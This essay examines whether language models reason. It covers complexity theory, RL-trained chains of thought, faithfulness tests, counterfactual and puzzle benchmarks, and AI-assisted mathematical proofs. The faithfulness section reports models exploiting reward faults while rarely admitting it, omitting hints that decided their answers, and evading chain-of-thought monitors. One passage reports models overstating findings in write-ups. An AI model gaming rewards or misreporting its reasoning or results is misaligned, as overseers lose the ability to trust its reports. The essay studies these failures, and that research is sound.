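The claim that no transformer can track the cups in one pass for lists of every length normally rests on an unproved conjecture, TC⁰ ≠ NC¹. *NC¹* is the class of problems that circuits can solve when each gate has at most two inputs and the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length. The method of combining neighbouring swaps fits this description. David Barrington showed in the 1980s that tracking rearrangements of five items is as hard as any problem in NC¹. If fixed-depth circuits with majority gates could do this for all lengths, TC⁰ and NC¹ would be the same class and the impossibility claim would be false. The argument requires at least five cups, because fixed-depth circuits can track four or fewer.

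He and colleagues listed the conjecture as open in September 2026, but AI systems have recently settled several old problems in this field, so it is worth checking for later results. Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026) describes a proof by an OpenAI model, published on 24 November, that the circuits needed to check a list for duplicates must grow faster than the list. Earlier bounds of this kind grew only in proportion to the input. The new result leaves the conjecture open because it concerns the number of gates, whereas TC⁰ and NC¹ differ in depth and both allow many more gates than the new bound requires.

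The conjecture is unnecessary if the model's numbers have a fixed number of bits, as in Li and colleagues' version. Mathematicians have proved that AC⁰ circuits can't tell whether a list contains an odd or an even number of 1s. Tracking cups is at least as hard, because you can work out from the final row whether the number of swaps was odd or even. Real models use numbers of fixed size, typically 16 or 32 bits. Theorists often let the number of bits grow slowly with the input anyway, because otherwise a transformer could not represent positions in a very long text.

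### How training made the traces longer

Models can learn to produce long chains of thought without companies writing thousands of long worked solutions for them. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a base model by reinforcement learning alone. DeepSeek prompted the model to write some thinking followed by an answer, and rewarded it for correct answers and for using the requested format, regardless of whether the thinking made sense.

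The training method compared the model's attempts at each problem with one another. If only one of four attempts is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The method subtracts the average, 0.25, and divides by the standard deviation, 0.43, so the correct attempt scores 1.73 and the others score -0.58 each. Every token in the correct attempt gets the same credit, including tokens in any digressions that contributed nothing.

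During R1-Zero's training, its typical response grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it began to go back over its work, sometimes after writing "wait". Its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult school competition, rose from 15.6% to over 70% on a single attempt. Its responses mixed languages and were often hard to read, so DeepSeek added training on readable examples for the released model, R1. Because R1's chain of thought is readable partly due to this separate training, its readability is weak evidence about how the model gets its answers.

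Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training creates new ability or makes existing ability more reliable. Suppose a base model solves a certain problem in 2% of its attempts. With 100 independent attempts, it will solve the problem at least once with a probability of

$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 0.87$$

Reinforcement learning could raise the success rate per attempt from 2% to 80% without producing any solution the base model would never have written. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models solved more problems when given many attempts. The researchers concluded that training had mostly selected among solutions the base models could already produce.

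*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) is further evidence for selection. Rewarding answers at random raised one Qwen model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by about 21 percentage points, compared with about 29 for rewarding correct answers. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the gain must have come from habits the model already had. The effect was largely absent in other model families.

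However, *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) found that longer training on more varied tasks produced solutions to some problems that the base model never solved, however many attempts it was given. Counting successes over many attempts also slightly overstates base models' ability. AIME answers, for example, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model can occasionally guess the right one after faulty reasoning.

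Selection clearly accounts for part of the gain, but in long solutions it is hard to distinguish selecting an ability from creating one. If each of 50 steps is right 90% of the time, all 50 will be right in about 0.5% of attempts, compared with about 60% if each step is right 99% of the time. A modest improvement in an ability the model already had can turn a problem it almost never solves into one it usually solves. Where a skill came from also doesn't settle whether using it is reasoning, since people too learn to reason partly by having their better attempts rewarded.

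### Whether the text is the reasoning

Even if a model needs its written steps to get the right answer, the steps might not work the way their wording suggests. He and colleagues stress that their theorems don't require the chain to be readable or to describe accurately how the model reaches its answer. A model could in principle track the cups in a private code that reads like remarks about the weather.

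To test how much real models depend on the text of their chains of thought, the researchers let open-weight models finish reasoning, replaced that text with filler, and forced an immediate answer. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell by 52 to 60 percentage points, depending on the model. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 82 points.

Such losses show that the models depended on their chains, but the reason may not be that one pass was too shallow. Qwen3-32B was right 62% of the time on a verbal version of the rearrangement problem with four rotations of an object when it could use its chain. With filler instead, no model exceeded 3%. Yet the models did just as badly without a chain on related problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve, and He and colleagues' own two-layer networks could follow about eight steps. Having to answer after meaningless text may itself have confused the models.

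Cutting the chain short shows more about when the answer appears. With the first half of its chain, Qwen3-32B solved 33% of the AIME 2024 problems, and the correct answer already appeared in that half for 38% of them. With the first three quarters, it solved 60%, and the correct answer appeared for 68%. So the model usually reached its answer as the chain went on, rather than starting with one and justifying it, as one would expect if writing the chain was part of finding the answer.

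Randomly reordering the sentences in a finished chain of intermediate steps changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points. This small effect is not very surprising, because a finished chain usually states the answer and the model only has to find the right sentence. Scrambling the individual tokens lowered accuracy as much as removing the chain.

### Training on wrong steps

Subbarao Kambhampati's group has made the most direct challenge to reading the steps literally. In *Beyond Semantics*, Stechly, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) trained transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes. The training examples included traces of A*, a standard search algorithm that keeps a list of squares to explore and repeatedly picks the most promising one. Because these traces follow strict rules, a program can check every step, which is rarely possible with a chain of thought in English.

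Models trained on traces gave much better solutions than models trained on solutions alone. But even models trained only on correct traces sometimes gave a correct path after an invalid trace. The researchers then paired each maze with the trace from a different maze, so the steps were unrelated to the problem. Models trained on these mismatched traces solved about half of the new mazes of the familiar type, about the same as models trained on correct traces. On some unfamiliar types of maze, they did better than the models trained on correct traces.

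This result doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that filler is useless. The theorems about filler concern text fixed without regard to the model's computation, whereas the maze models generated their own tokens. Those tokens could have carried useful information in a form that a checker for A* would not recognise. The mazes might also have been small enough to solve in one pass, with the traces helping during training in some other way. The experiment doesn't distinguish these explanations, but it does show that a trace can look like a search, and improve the answers of a model trained on such traces, without being a search of the maze being solved.

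*LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) studied larger models and reached a more limited conclusion. It trained an existing language model on long worked solutions. When all the solutions ended in wrong answers, accuracy was only 3.2% lower than with correct ones. Shuffling or deleting steps lowered accuracy much more. A wrong solution to a maths problem still contains many valid steps, and the model could learn from it how to set up a problem, try an approach and check the result. This finding fits the idea that the connections between steps matter, but the mismatched maze traces are harder to explain that way.

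Millière and Buckner use such studies to question the comparison with a person working on paper. When someone writes out a proof, each line is a key part of the input to the next, but they argue that this isn't necessarily true of a reasoning model. In the cups example, one could test this by changing a row halfway through and seeing whether the later rows change accordingly. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran tests of this kind in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, inserting mistakes into an earlier model's chains of thought. The final answer changed much more often on some tasks than on others. Whether a model depends on the written steps evidently has to be judged for particular answers rather than for language models in general.

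### Hints that go unmentioned

A chain of thought can also leave out what decided the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain option, or an answer hidden in the data accompanying the question. If a model switched to the suggested option when given the hint, the hint had very probably changed its answer. They then checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint.

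Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. More reinforcement learning on correct answers raised the figure at first, but it levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In a related experiment, models learned to exploit faults in how a program awarded rewards. They did this in more than 99% of cases, but in most settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time. Both named models date from early 2025, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

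One reply is that a model can follow such a hint in a single pass. It can pick the option that a professor favours without writing out any steps, so it doesn't have to mention the hint. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) distinguish chains that rationalise an answer from chains that compute it. When they made the hints complicated enough to require several steps, the models wrote those steps out. This agrees with the theory that a model has to store the intermediate results of a long serial calculation somewhere. But those results need not be in plain language, and newer models solve more hard problems without visible steps.

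Another reply is that people also misreport their reasons. In an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977), shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They tended to pick the pair on the far right, but they cited qualities such as the knit, and none gave position as a reason. If an inaccurate report were enough to show that no reasoning took place, much human reasoning would not count as reasoning either. This comparison doesn't make a model's reports any more reliable, though.

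The chain that tracks the cups is a strong case of reasoning under the computational definitions. If each row really determines the next, the model applies one truth-preserving procedure to whatever arrangement it has just written. The whole loop of passes and the text they produce then does the reasoning, and a single pass may contribute only one small step.

If editing a row changed the answer, that would show that the written premises cause the conclusion, but Boghossian's taking condition requires more than causation, as his example of the depressive shows. When a model follows a hint and writes down a different justification, it didn't reach the conclusion because of the stated premises, so the written argument doesn't meet the condition. The model might still have inferred its answer from the hint, since a professor's opinion is a good premise. In that case it would have been reasoning,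 but not by the argument it wrote down.

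## Whether performance survives unfamiliar problems

Testing a model on altered problems is easier than tracing its circuits, and it works even when a company keeps the model's weights secret. If a model answers from stored examples, its score should fall when someone changes the names or numbers in a problem but leaves the logic alone, and fall further on problems unlike anything in the training text. A model that uses a general procedure should be able to solve both kinds of problem.

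A lower score can have several causes, though. In one school problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, which makes 190. A model that read this question during training might remember the 190, which researchers call *contamination*. Changing 44 to 45 would expose this, because the correct answer becomes 193. Another model might rely on shallow cues, such as subtracting whenever the text mentions something smaller. It would still answer correctly with new numbers, but not if the problem mentioned that a few of the kiwis were small. A model with a good procedure can also fail because the problem needs more steps than it can carry out without error. That is a limit on the model, but it doesn't indicate that the model is retrieving answers. People do worse on some altered problems too, so a drop doesn't by itself show that a system isn't reasoning.

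### Arithmetic in base 9

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, took 11 tasks that language models did well and changed a background rule in each to create what they called *counterfactual tasks*. One was two-digit addition in base 9, where the digits run from 0 to 8 and each place is worth nine times the place to its right. In base 9, 35 + 48 is 84, not 83, because 5 plus 8 makes thirteen, which is one nine and four ones, so you write 4 and carry 1. Other tasks used a version of the programming language Python that counts list items from 1 instead of 0, a chessboard with the knights and bishops swapped, and logic problems with premises that contradict common sense.

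A model might fail such a task only because it hadn't understood the new rule, so the researchers added an easier question to check, such as which number follows 18 in base 9 (20). GPT-4 usually passed these checks and still did much worse on the altered tasks than on the ordinary ones. On arithmetic, some models' accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero.

The models did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which hardly anyone uses. Difficulty doesn't explain this, because carrying works the same way in all of them. It might explain part of the gap between bases 10 and 11, since base 11 is arguably a little harder. Giving GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap with base 10, but a substantial part of it remained in bases 9, 11 and 16.

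Most models still beat chance on most of the altered tasks, and models that did better on the ordinary version usually did better on the altered one. Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and reciting lie on a continuum. The behavior of the small network is consistent with this, since it learned to follow variables but kept its old shortcut for the cases where the shortcut worked.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024) ran a similar test with letter puzzles. If "abcd" changes to "abce", "ijkl" should change to "ijkm", and the same rule applies when the alphabet is reordered. People still did well with shuffled alphabets, but the GPT models' performance fell sharply. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied that the difficulty lay in counting positions in an unfamiliar alphabet, not in seeing the analogy. When they let GPT-4 count by running code, it could solve the new versions. The same failure can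 therefore look like an inability to see the analogy or the lack of a counting tool, depending on whether the experimenters let the model run code.

Reasoning models narrowed these gaps early. McCoy and colleagues (2024) tested o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and found especially large gains on rare variants of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first. But o1 still did better when the task or the right answer was common.

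### New numbers and an irrelevant kiwi

The best-known test of this kind uses school mathematics. In the Apple study *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of word problems that need only the four basic operations, into templates with blanks for names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times. They also made some versions harder by adding clauses, and added to others a remark that sounds relevant but isn't. In one problem about kiwis, the remark was that five of Sunday's kiwis were a bit smaller than average.

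The scores of some of the 25 models, in per cent, were:

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

The drop from new names and numbers is the weakest result, although it is the one that would point to contamination. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) uses Mirzadeh and colleagues' paper as a case study in how weak statistics lead to overconfidence. One model, Phi-3.5-mini, fell from 88% to 82.1%, but the first score came from 100 questions and has a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the 5.9-point drop could easily be due to chance. Mirzadeh and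 colleagues accept that their results aren't statistically significant under Ivanova's assumptions, though they prefer their own.

GSM-Symbolic also emphasizes how much each model's score varied between the 50 sets of questions. For Gemma2-9b, the best and worst sets were more than 12 points apart. But a model with a 79% chance of getting any question right would vary this much on sets of 100 through luck alone. Its scores would have a standard deviation of about 4 points, and the paper reports 3. The variation shows that the model makes mistakes on questions it can sometimes answer, but not that it is matching questions to remembered ones.

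The irrelevant remark lowered scores far more, and a drop of 67 points is too large to depend on the choice of statistical test. Several models, including o1-mini, subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. This mistake may be excusable, since school problems rarely contain useless information and a pupil could suspect a trick. It is harder to excuse the mistake on another problem, in which Liam buys goods costing $291 in total and the question asks what he should pay now, given that prices were 10% lower last year. The o1-preview model took off the 10% and answered $261.90 instead of $291.

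The models seem to have relied on shallow cues, because they turned a phrase into an operation without checking whether the question called for it. Adding eight worked versions of the same question to the prompt, all without the irrelevant remark, mostly did not help. However, a model that is easily distracted may still have a general procedure for the parts of the problem it identifies correctly.

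The table also shows that the weaknesses faded unevenly. Two extra clauses cut the smaller models' scores by about half or more and made no difference to o1-preview, but the irrelevant remark still lowered its score by 15 points. The newest models in the paper date from 2024, but it "continues to be commonly referenced", according to *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

### Apple's four puzzles

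In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, also at Apple, published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They wanted problems that they could make harder one step at a time without changing the rules, and chose four puzzles:

| Puzzle | Task | Length of the shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move *n* disks to another peg, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | $2^n - 1$ moves |
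| Checker Jumping | Swap *n* red and *n* blue checkers in a row with one empty square | $(n+1)^2 - 1$ moves |
| River Crossing | Ferry *n* actors and their *n* agents over a river, with no actor near someone else's agent unless their own is there | 11 crossings for three pairs |
| Blocks World | Rearrange *n* stacked blocks, moving only the top block of a stack | Roughly proportional to *n* |

The researchers compared reasoning models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking turned on, with versions that answered directly. The models had to write out every move, and a program checked the list. The direct versions did as well or better on the easiest puzzles, while the reasoning versions did better on medium-sized ones. On larger puzzles, the accuracy of both fell to zero for all four types of puzzle.

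Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved Tower of Hanoi nearly every time with five disks, which takes 31 moves. With ten disks, it typically made its first mistake around move 100 of 1,023. In River Crossing, it failed with only three pairs, after about four moves. Apple's researchers attributed this difference to the internet having many Tower of Hanoi solutions but few River Crossing solutions with more than two pairs. In Checker Jumping and Blocks World, too, accuracy fell as the researchers added pieces, eventually reaching zero.

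As puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of room to write more. Giving them the algorithm for Tower of Hanoi barely helped, even though they then only had to follow it.

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, appeared within days. Its human author, Alex Lawsen, listed Anthropic's model Claude Opus as a co-author, and later said he had meant the paper as a joke and it contained mistakes. But some of its objections were good. Models sometimes stopped listing moves and wrote that the pattern continued, which the checking program counted as failure. When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, models could write one. He also pointed out that River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. Apple had used that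 boat size, so it had marked models wrong for not solving puzzles that have no solution.

These objections explain only some of the failures. If each move takes ten tokens to write, a ten-disk puzzle needs about 10,000 tokens and a thirteen-disk puzzle needs about 82,000, which is more than the 64,000 that Apple allowed. The limit could explain failures on the largest puzzles, but not a mistake at move 100. The unsolvable crossings also don't explain the failure with three pairs.

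A small rate of error explains more. If a model makes each move correctly 99% of the time, its chance of a perfect solution is

$$0.99^{31} \approx 0.73 \quad\text{for five disks, and}\quad 0.99^{1023} \approx 0.00003 \quad\text{for ten.}$$

A model with a 99.9% chance of getting each move right would solve the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes at least 1,023 moves, about 36% of the time. Its score falls sharply as disks are added, even though it chooses each move the same way.

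Later experiments partly support this reading. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, 2025) asked models for a few moves at a time, so they didn't have to write a long solution at once. The models still had trouble with Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks. But when River Crossing puzzles were limited to those with solutions, models solved cases with more than 100 pairs. Larger crossings aren't necessarily harder, since a boat that holds four can take any number of pairs across by repeating one pattern. Meyerson and colleagues (2025) solved Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. They had language models work out one move per call, with several calls voting on each move.

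Apple's study established that reasoning models of early 2025 couldn't reliably carry out a simple known procedure for hundreds of steps, and that they often stopped early. This is a real limit, because a conventional program can run such a procedure easily. But it is poor evidence that the models were only imitating thought, since a person reciting 1,023 moves without notes would probably make a mistake too. In the million-move solution, the researchers' program divided up the work and kept track of the disks, so the model and the program produced the solution together.

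### A mirage in very small models

Two months later, *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) made a broader claim. Because nobody knows exactly what data a commercial model was trained on, the Arizona State University researchers trained very small transformers from scratch on artificial data that they controlled completely.

The data were strings of letters and two operations. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, so CAFE becomes PNSR. The other moves the last letter to the front, so CAFE becomes ECAF. The networks learned to apply two operations in a row and to write out the intermediate string, as in a chain of thought.

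The networks were right 100% of the time on combinations of operations they had seen in training, but only 0.01% of the time when a test combined familiar operations in a new way. Networks trained only on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters. The networks often wrote a fluent chain of steps that ended in the wrong answer. Sometimes they reached the right answer through the wrong steps, because the two operations give the same result in either order, so CAFE becomes RPNS both ways. A little training on the new combinations quickly fixed the failures, but the researchers considered this a patch rather than real generalisation.

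The experiment shows that chain-of-thought training doesn't automatically produce a general procedure, and that a chain of thought can be fluent but useless. It can't show that chain of thought is a mirage in large models. There were so few combinations to learn that the networks hardly needed to learn the operations as separate parts. The network that learned to follow variables was also small and trained from scratch, but it learned a general procedure from much more varied examples. The variety of the training data probably explains the difference between these results better than chain of thought does.

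### Games without instructions

Large models can be tested on unfamiliar material too, as long as people keep creating new problems. The ARC Prize foundation runs a series of such tests based on François Chollet's definition of intelligence. *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced the current version, which consists of hundreds of small turn-based games designed by people. The player gets no instructions, rules or stated goal, and has to work out how to win by trial and error.

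In the spring, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. The best scores then rose rapidly. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in July, 99.95% for GPT-6 in early September, and 100% for GPT-6.2 in November.

The highest scores depend on how the model keeps track of a game. In the foundation's standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. An alternative, the provider adapter, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with the adapter. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that by December the best standard score was 81.2%, from Claude Fable 5.2, while GPT-6.2 Astra had 70.3%. People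 don't forget their thoughts after each move, so the adapter arguably allows a fairer comparison with them, but the standard set-up better tests whether a model can decide what is worth remembering.

The number of actions Astra took is stronger evidence of reasoning than its score. About 500 members of the public had played the games, and with the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels. A model that found solutions by trying everything would need many more. Astra also recorded the rules of each game in its notes, using a shorthand it made up, with entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a planned sequence. This is what one would expect from a model that was working out rules and applying them, although a note doesn't prove that the model followed it.

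Developers could have trained models on the public games since March, so even a new game was a familiar type of puzzle. ARC Prize doesn't call the result general intelligence, because the games are small and predictable, with fixed goals. Still, retrieval alone doesn't easily explain how a model can learn a new game in fewer moves than people do.

### Problems that nobody had solved

Open problems in mathematics rule out the simplest kind of contamination, because training text can't contain a proof that doesn't exist yet. Mathematicians using AI have solved hundreds of these problems since September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*. Models and people divided the work differently in each case.

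Two of the problems concern how fast a computer can solve a task. The 3SUM problem asks whether a list of *n* numbers contains three that add up to zero, and the obvious methods take time proportional to $n^2$. The all-pairs shortest paths problem asks for the shortest route between every two points in a network, and the standard method takes time proportional to $n^3$. Computer scientists had long assumed that nobody could lower either exponent, and had built many other results on that assumption. In October 2026, Alman and Vassilevska Williams lowered both, to 1.9992 and 2.9995, in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...*. The gain is theoretical, since the 3SUM speedup of $n^{0.0008}$ is only a factor of about 1.017 for a billion numbers. Vassilevska Williams explained in a note that an internal Anthropic model had produced the proof, and that she and Alman had simplified and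 strengthened it.

The invariant subspace problem is about operators, which turn each vector in a space into another vector. A subspace, such as a line or plane through the origin, is invariant if the operator keeps all its vectors inside it. The problem is whether every operator has an invariant subspace other than the two trivial ones, the zero vector alone and the whole space. In a complex space with finitely many dimensions (two or more), the answer is yes, because every operator has some direction along which it only scales vectors. For decades, mathematicians asked whether this also holds in a separable complex Hilbert space, the standard infinite-dimensional setting.

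An internal Claude model found an operator without such a subspace, and Anthropic published the proof on 2 December. Chip.pl's *Claude rzuca wyzwanie matematyce* (2026) describes a construction that joins larger and larger finite-dimensional spaces. It uses *nilpotent* operators, which send every vector to zero if you apply them enough times. For example, an operator that turns (a, b, c) into (0, a, b) gives zero after three applications. Small adjustments then let the sequence of operators approach a single operator on the infinite-dimensional space.

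Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument and improved its presentation. The argument is also written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. In *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), Go Check Yourself describes an independent rebuild that passed three separate proof checkers. The auditors also confirmed that the formal statement concerns Hilbert spaces, not the broader class of Banach spaces, for which mathematicians already had counterexamples.

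The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is much more famous. It concerns the zeta function, which for suitable values of *s* is the sum

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \cdots$$

The Riemann zeta function, when extended to the other complex numbers, equals zero at the negative even integers and at infinitely many other points. The Riemann hypothesis is that all those other points have real part 1/2, which limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had developed with Claude. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* gives its size as about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. Specialists from the Lean community confirmed the proof the day after its release.

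Alpöge credits both himself and Claude with a large part of the work, in an account quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge planned to combine two ideas that had worked together in a simpler setting, and guided the search to a similar situation for the real problem. The proof builds on an argument that the mathematician Stepanov used for a related problem about functions. Stepanov used differentiation to detect when a function is zero several times over at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious derivative, so the proof uses a long chain of *theta lifts*, which turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. Claude proposed how long the chain should be. Near the end, Alpöge wrote, Claude "far outpaced" him.

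Alpöge doesn't yet understand all of the proof, and neither does anyone else, as the Oxford mathematician James Maynard pointed out. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Maynard was excited to see the problem solved but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI. Brian Conrad, who had supervised the person who wrote a rival proof without AI, criticised Alpöge for releasing something he didn't fully understand, according to *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026).

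### From a correct proof to the search behind it

A proof checker verifies that each line follows from earlier ones, regardless of how the lines were produced, and a finished proof omits the failed attempts. So a perfect proof could in principle come from a process nothing like reasoning, such as writing random symbols and keeping whatever passed the checker.

In practice this is impossible without some help. Suppose each new step has an even chance of being valid. An argument of 100 steps is then valid throughout with a probability of $2^{-100}$, or about one in $10^{30}$. If a checker rejects each bad step immediately, reaching 100 valid steps takes only about 200 attempts in all. But nearly all sequences of valid steps don't produce an interesting result, and a checker doesn't provide a direction. Somebody or something had to judge that a chain of theta lifts could replace a derivative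 before anyone had a proof that it would.

In July 2026, Alpöge and a Claude model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about when certain functions built from polynomials can be reversed, by finding a function that violates it. The mathematician Andrew Blumberg was unimpressed, pointing out in The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI's solution to a math mystery* that there are a great many polynomials and that machines can check more of them than people can. A search could in principle find such an example by luck and confirm it with a calculation. His objection doesn't apply to the invariant subspace result, although it is also a counterexample. Nobody can test an operator against every subspace of an infinite space, so the model needed an argument as well as an example.

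One could still say that the models recombine what they have read, and this seems partly right for an earlier step towards the Riemann hypothesis, which an OpenAI model proved in October. Jonathan Keating of Oxford found that the proof of that step contained many familiar ideas that people had toyed with but not managed to put together. His first impression of the full proof was that it was quite different, though it also descends from Stepanov's argument. Human mathematicians also carry old methods over to new settings, so if interpolation includes this, it no longer contrasts with reasoning.

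Reports could also mislead by leaving out the problems a model failed to solve. This is a bigger concern for a list of solved problems than for the Riemann hypothesis, which people had named in advance as a test.

The new proofs are strong evidence of reasoning under the computational definitions, because producing them took steps that worked on unfamiliar content and a way of choosing between those steps. The proofs don't show what mechanism produced them, and they aren't evidence about the model alone, since the process in the Riemann case included Alpöge's guidance. Boghossian's question of whether the model took its premises to support its conclusions is still open, because a proof checker doesn't test for that.

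### Easy questions and a missing invention

Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* suggests that the ability that produced these proofs may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming. Current models still make mistakes on questions that people find easy. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues (2026) at Google collected 544 such questions, based on ones that some model had already got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right on repeated tries and on close variants of a question.

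The drop means that these models sometimes miss questions they can also answer, because requiring consistency would not lower their scores if they always failed on the same 3% of questions. Random slips could produce a drop of this size, because a model that is right 97% of the time, independently on each try, gets all five tries right 86% of the time. Sensitivity to wording, which Højer's measures of consistency would detect, could also produce it. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with those than with text. So most of the remaining errors on this test may come from misreading the picture rather than reasoning badly about it.

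*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, tested whether models could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently devised. The models could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. Of the two models that had not seen the human method, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of its gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their findings in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are not a fair comparison.

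Experiments on training methods are slow, costly and noisy, whereas a proof checker can definitively check every step. This may be why the same generation of systems did so well at proofs and so poorly at work on training methods. Epoch's test covered only one invention, though, and the models it tested fairly were older than those that produced the autumn's proofs.

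## How far human reasoning is pattern matching

When a language model gets a problem wrong because of an irrelevant remark about small kiwis, sceptics often conclude that it was matching patterns and not reasoning. Millière and Buckner describe a common reply, that people fail in similar ways and we still say they reason. The reply relies on what psychologists call a *content effect*, the well-documented fact that how well people handle the logic of a problem depends on what the problem is about.

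### Four cards and an underage drinker

The most famous example is the selection task, which the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1966. Participants see four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, showing A, K, 4 and 7. They are asked which cards they must turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other.

You have to turn the A and the 7, because an odd number behind the A or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. The K doesn't matter, since the rule is only about vowels, and neither does the 4, since any letter may go with an even number. According to *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions*, only five of the first 128 students who tried the problem got it right. Of the 128, 46% wanted to turn the A and the 4, and 33% just the A.

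The same task can be set in a bar, where the cards stand for people and show "beer", "soda", "25" and "16". The rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21. The right cards are "beer" and "16", which correspond to the A and the 7. Nautilus reports that 75% of people solved a version of this problem in 1982, when Richard Griggs and James Cox asked them to imagine that they were police officers.

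People may choose the A and the 4 because these cards match the words in the rule, which is a simpler explanation than that they are trying to confirm it. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments with negated rules, such as "if a card has a vowel on one side, it does not have an even number on the other." People still tended to pick the cards that matched the words in the rule. Psychologists call this *matching bias*. It is a plain case of pattern matching in people, and with this negated rule it produces the right answer, the A and the 4.

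People can fail the task even though they understand the rule. Stenning and van Lambalgen point out in *Semantics as a Foundation for Psychology* that almost everyone who sees both sides of a card with a 7 and an A recognises that it breaks the rule. The difficulty is working out which hidden sides matter. Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater deny that the usual choices are irrational. *From is to ought, and back* explains that they interpret the rule as a claim about how probable an even number is given a vowel. On this interpretation, a card that can't refute a strict rule may still be useful evidence about the probability.

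### Roses, mice and belief bias

Syllogisms show a similar effect. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, give these two examples:

- All flowers need water. Roses need water. Therefore, roses are flowers.
- All insects need oxygen. Mice need oxygen. Therefore, mice are insects.

Both arguments have the same form, and both are invalid, because things other than flowers also need water. The first is much easier to accept because its conclusion is true. In a 1983 experiment by Jonathan Evans and colleagues, people accepted invalid arguments about 90% of the time if the conclusion was believable. This is called *belief bias*. People also sometimes reject valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, but that effect was weaker. An example of such an argument is "All mammals walk. Whales are mammals. Therefore,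 whales walk."

### The same effects in language models

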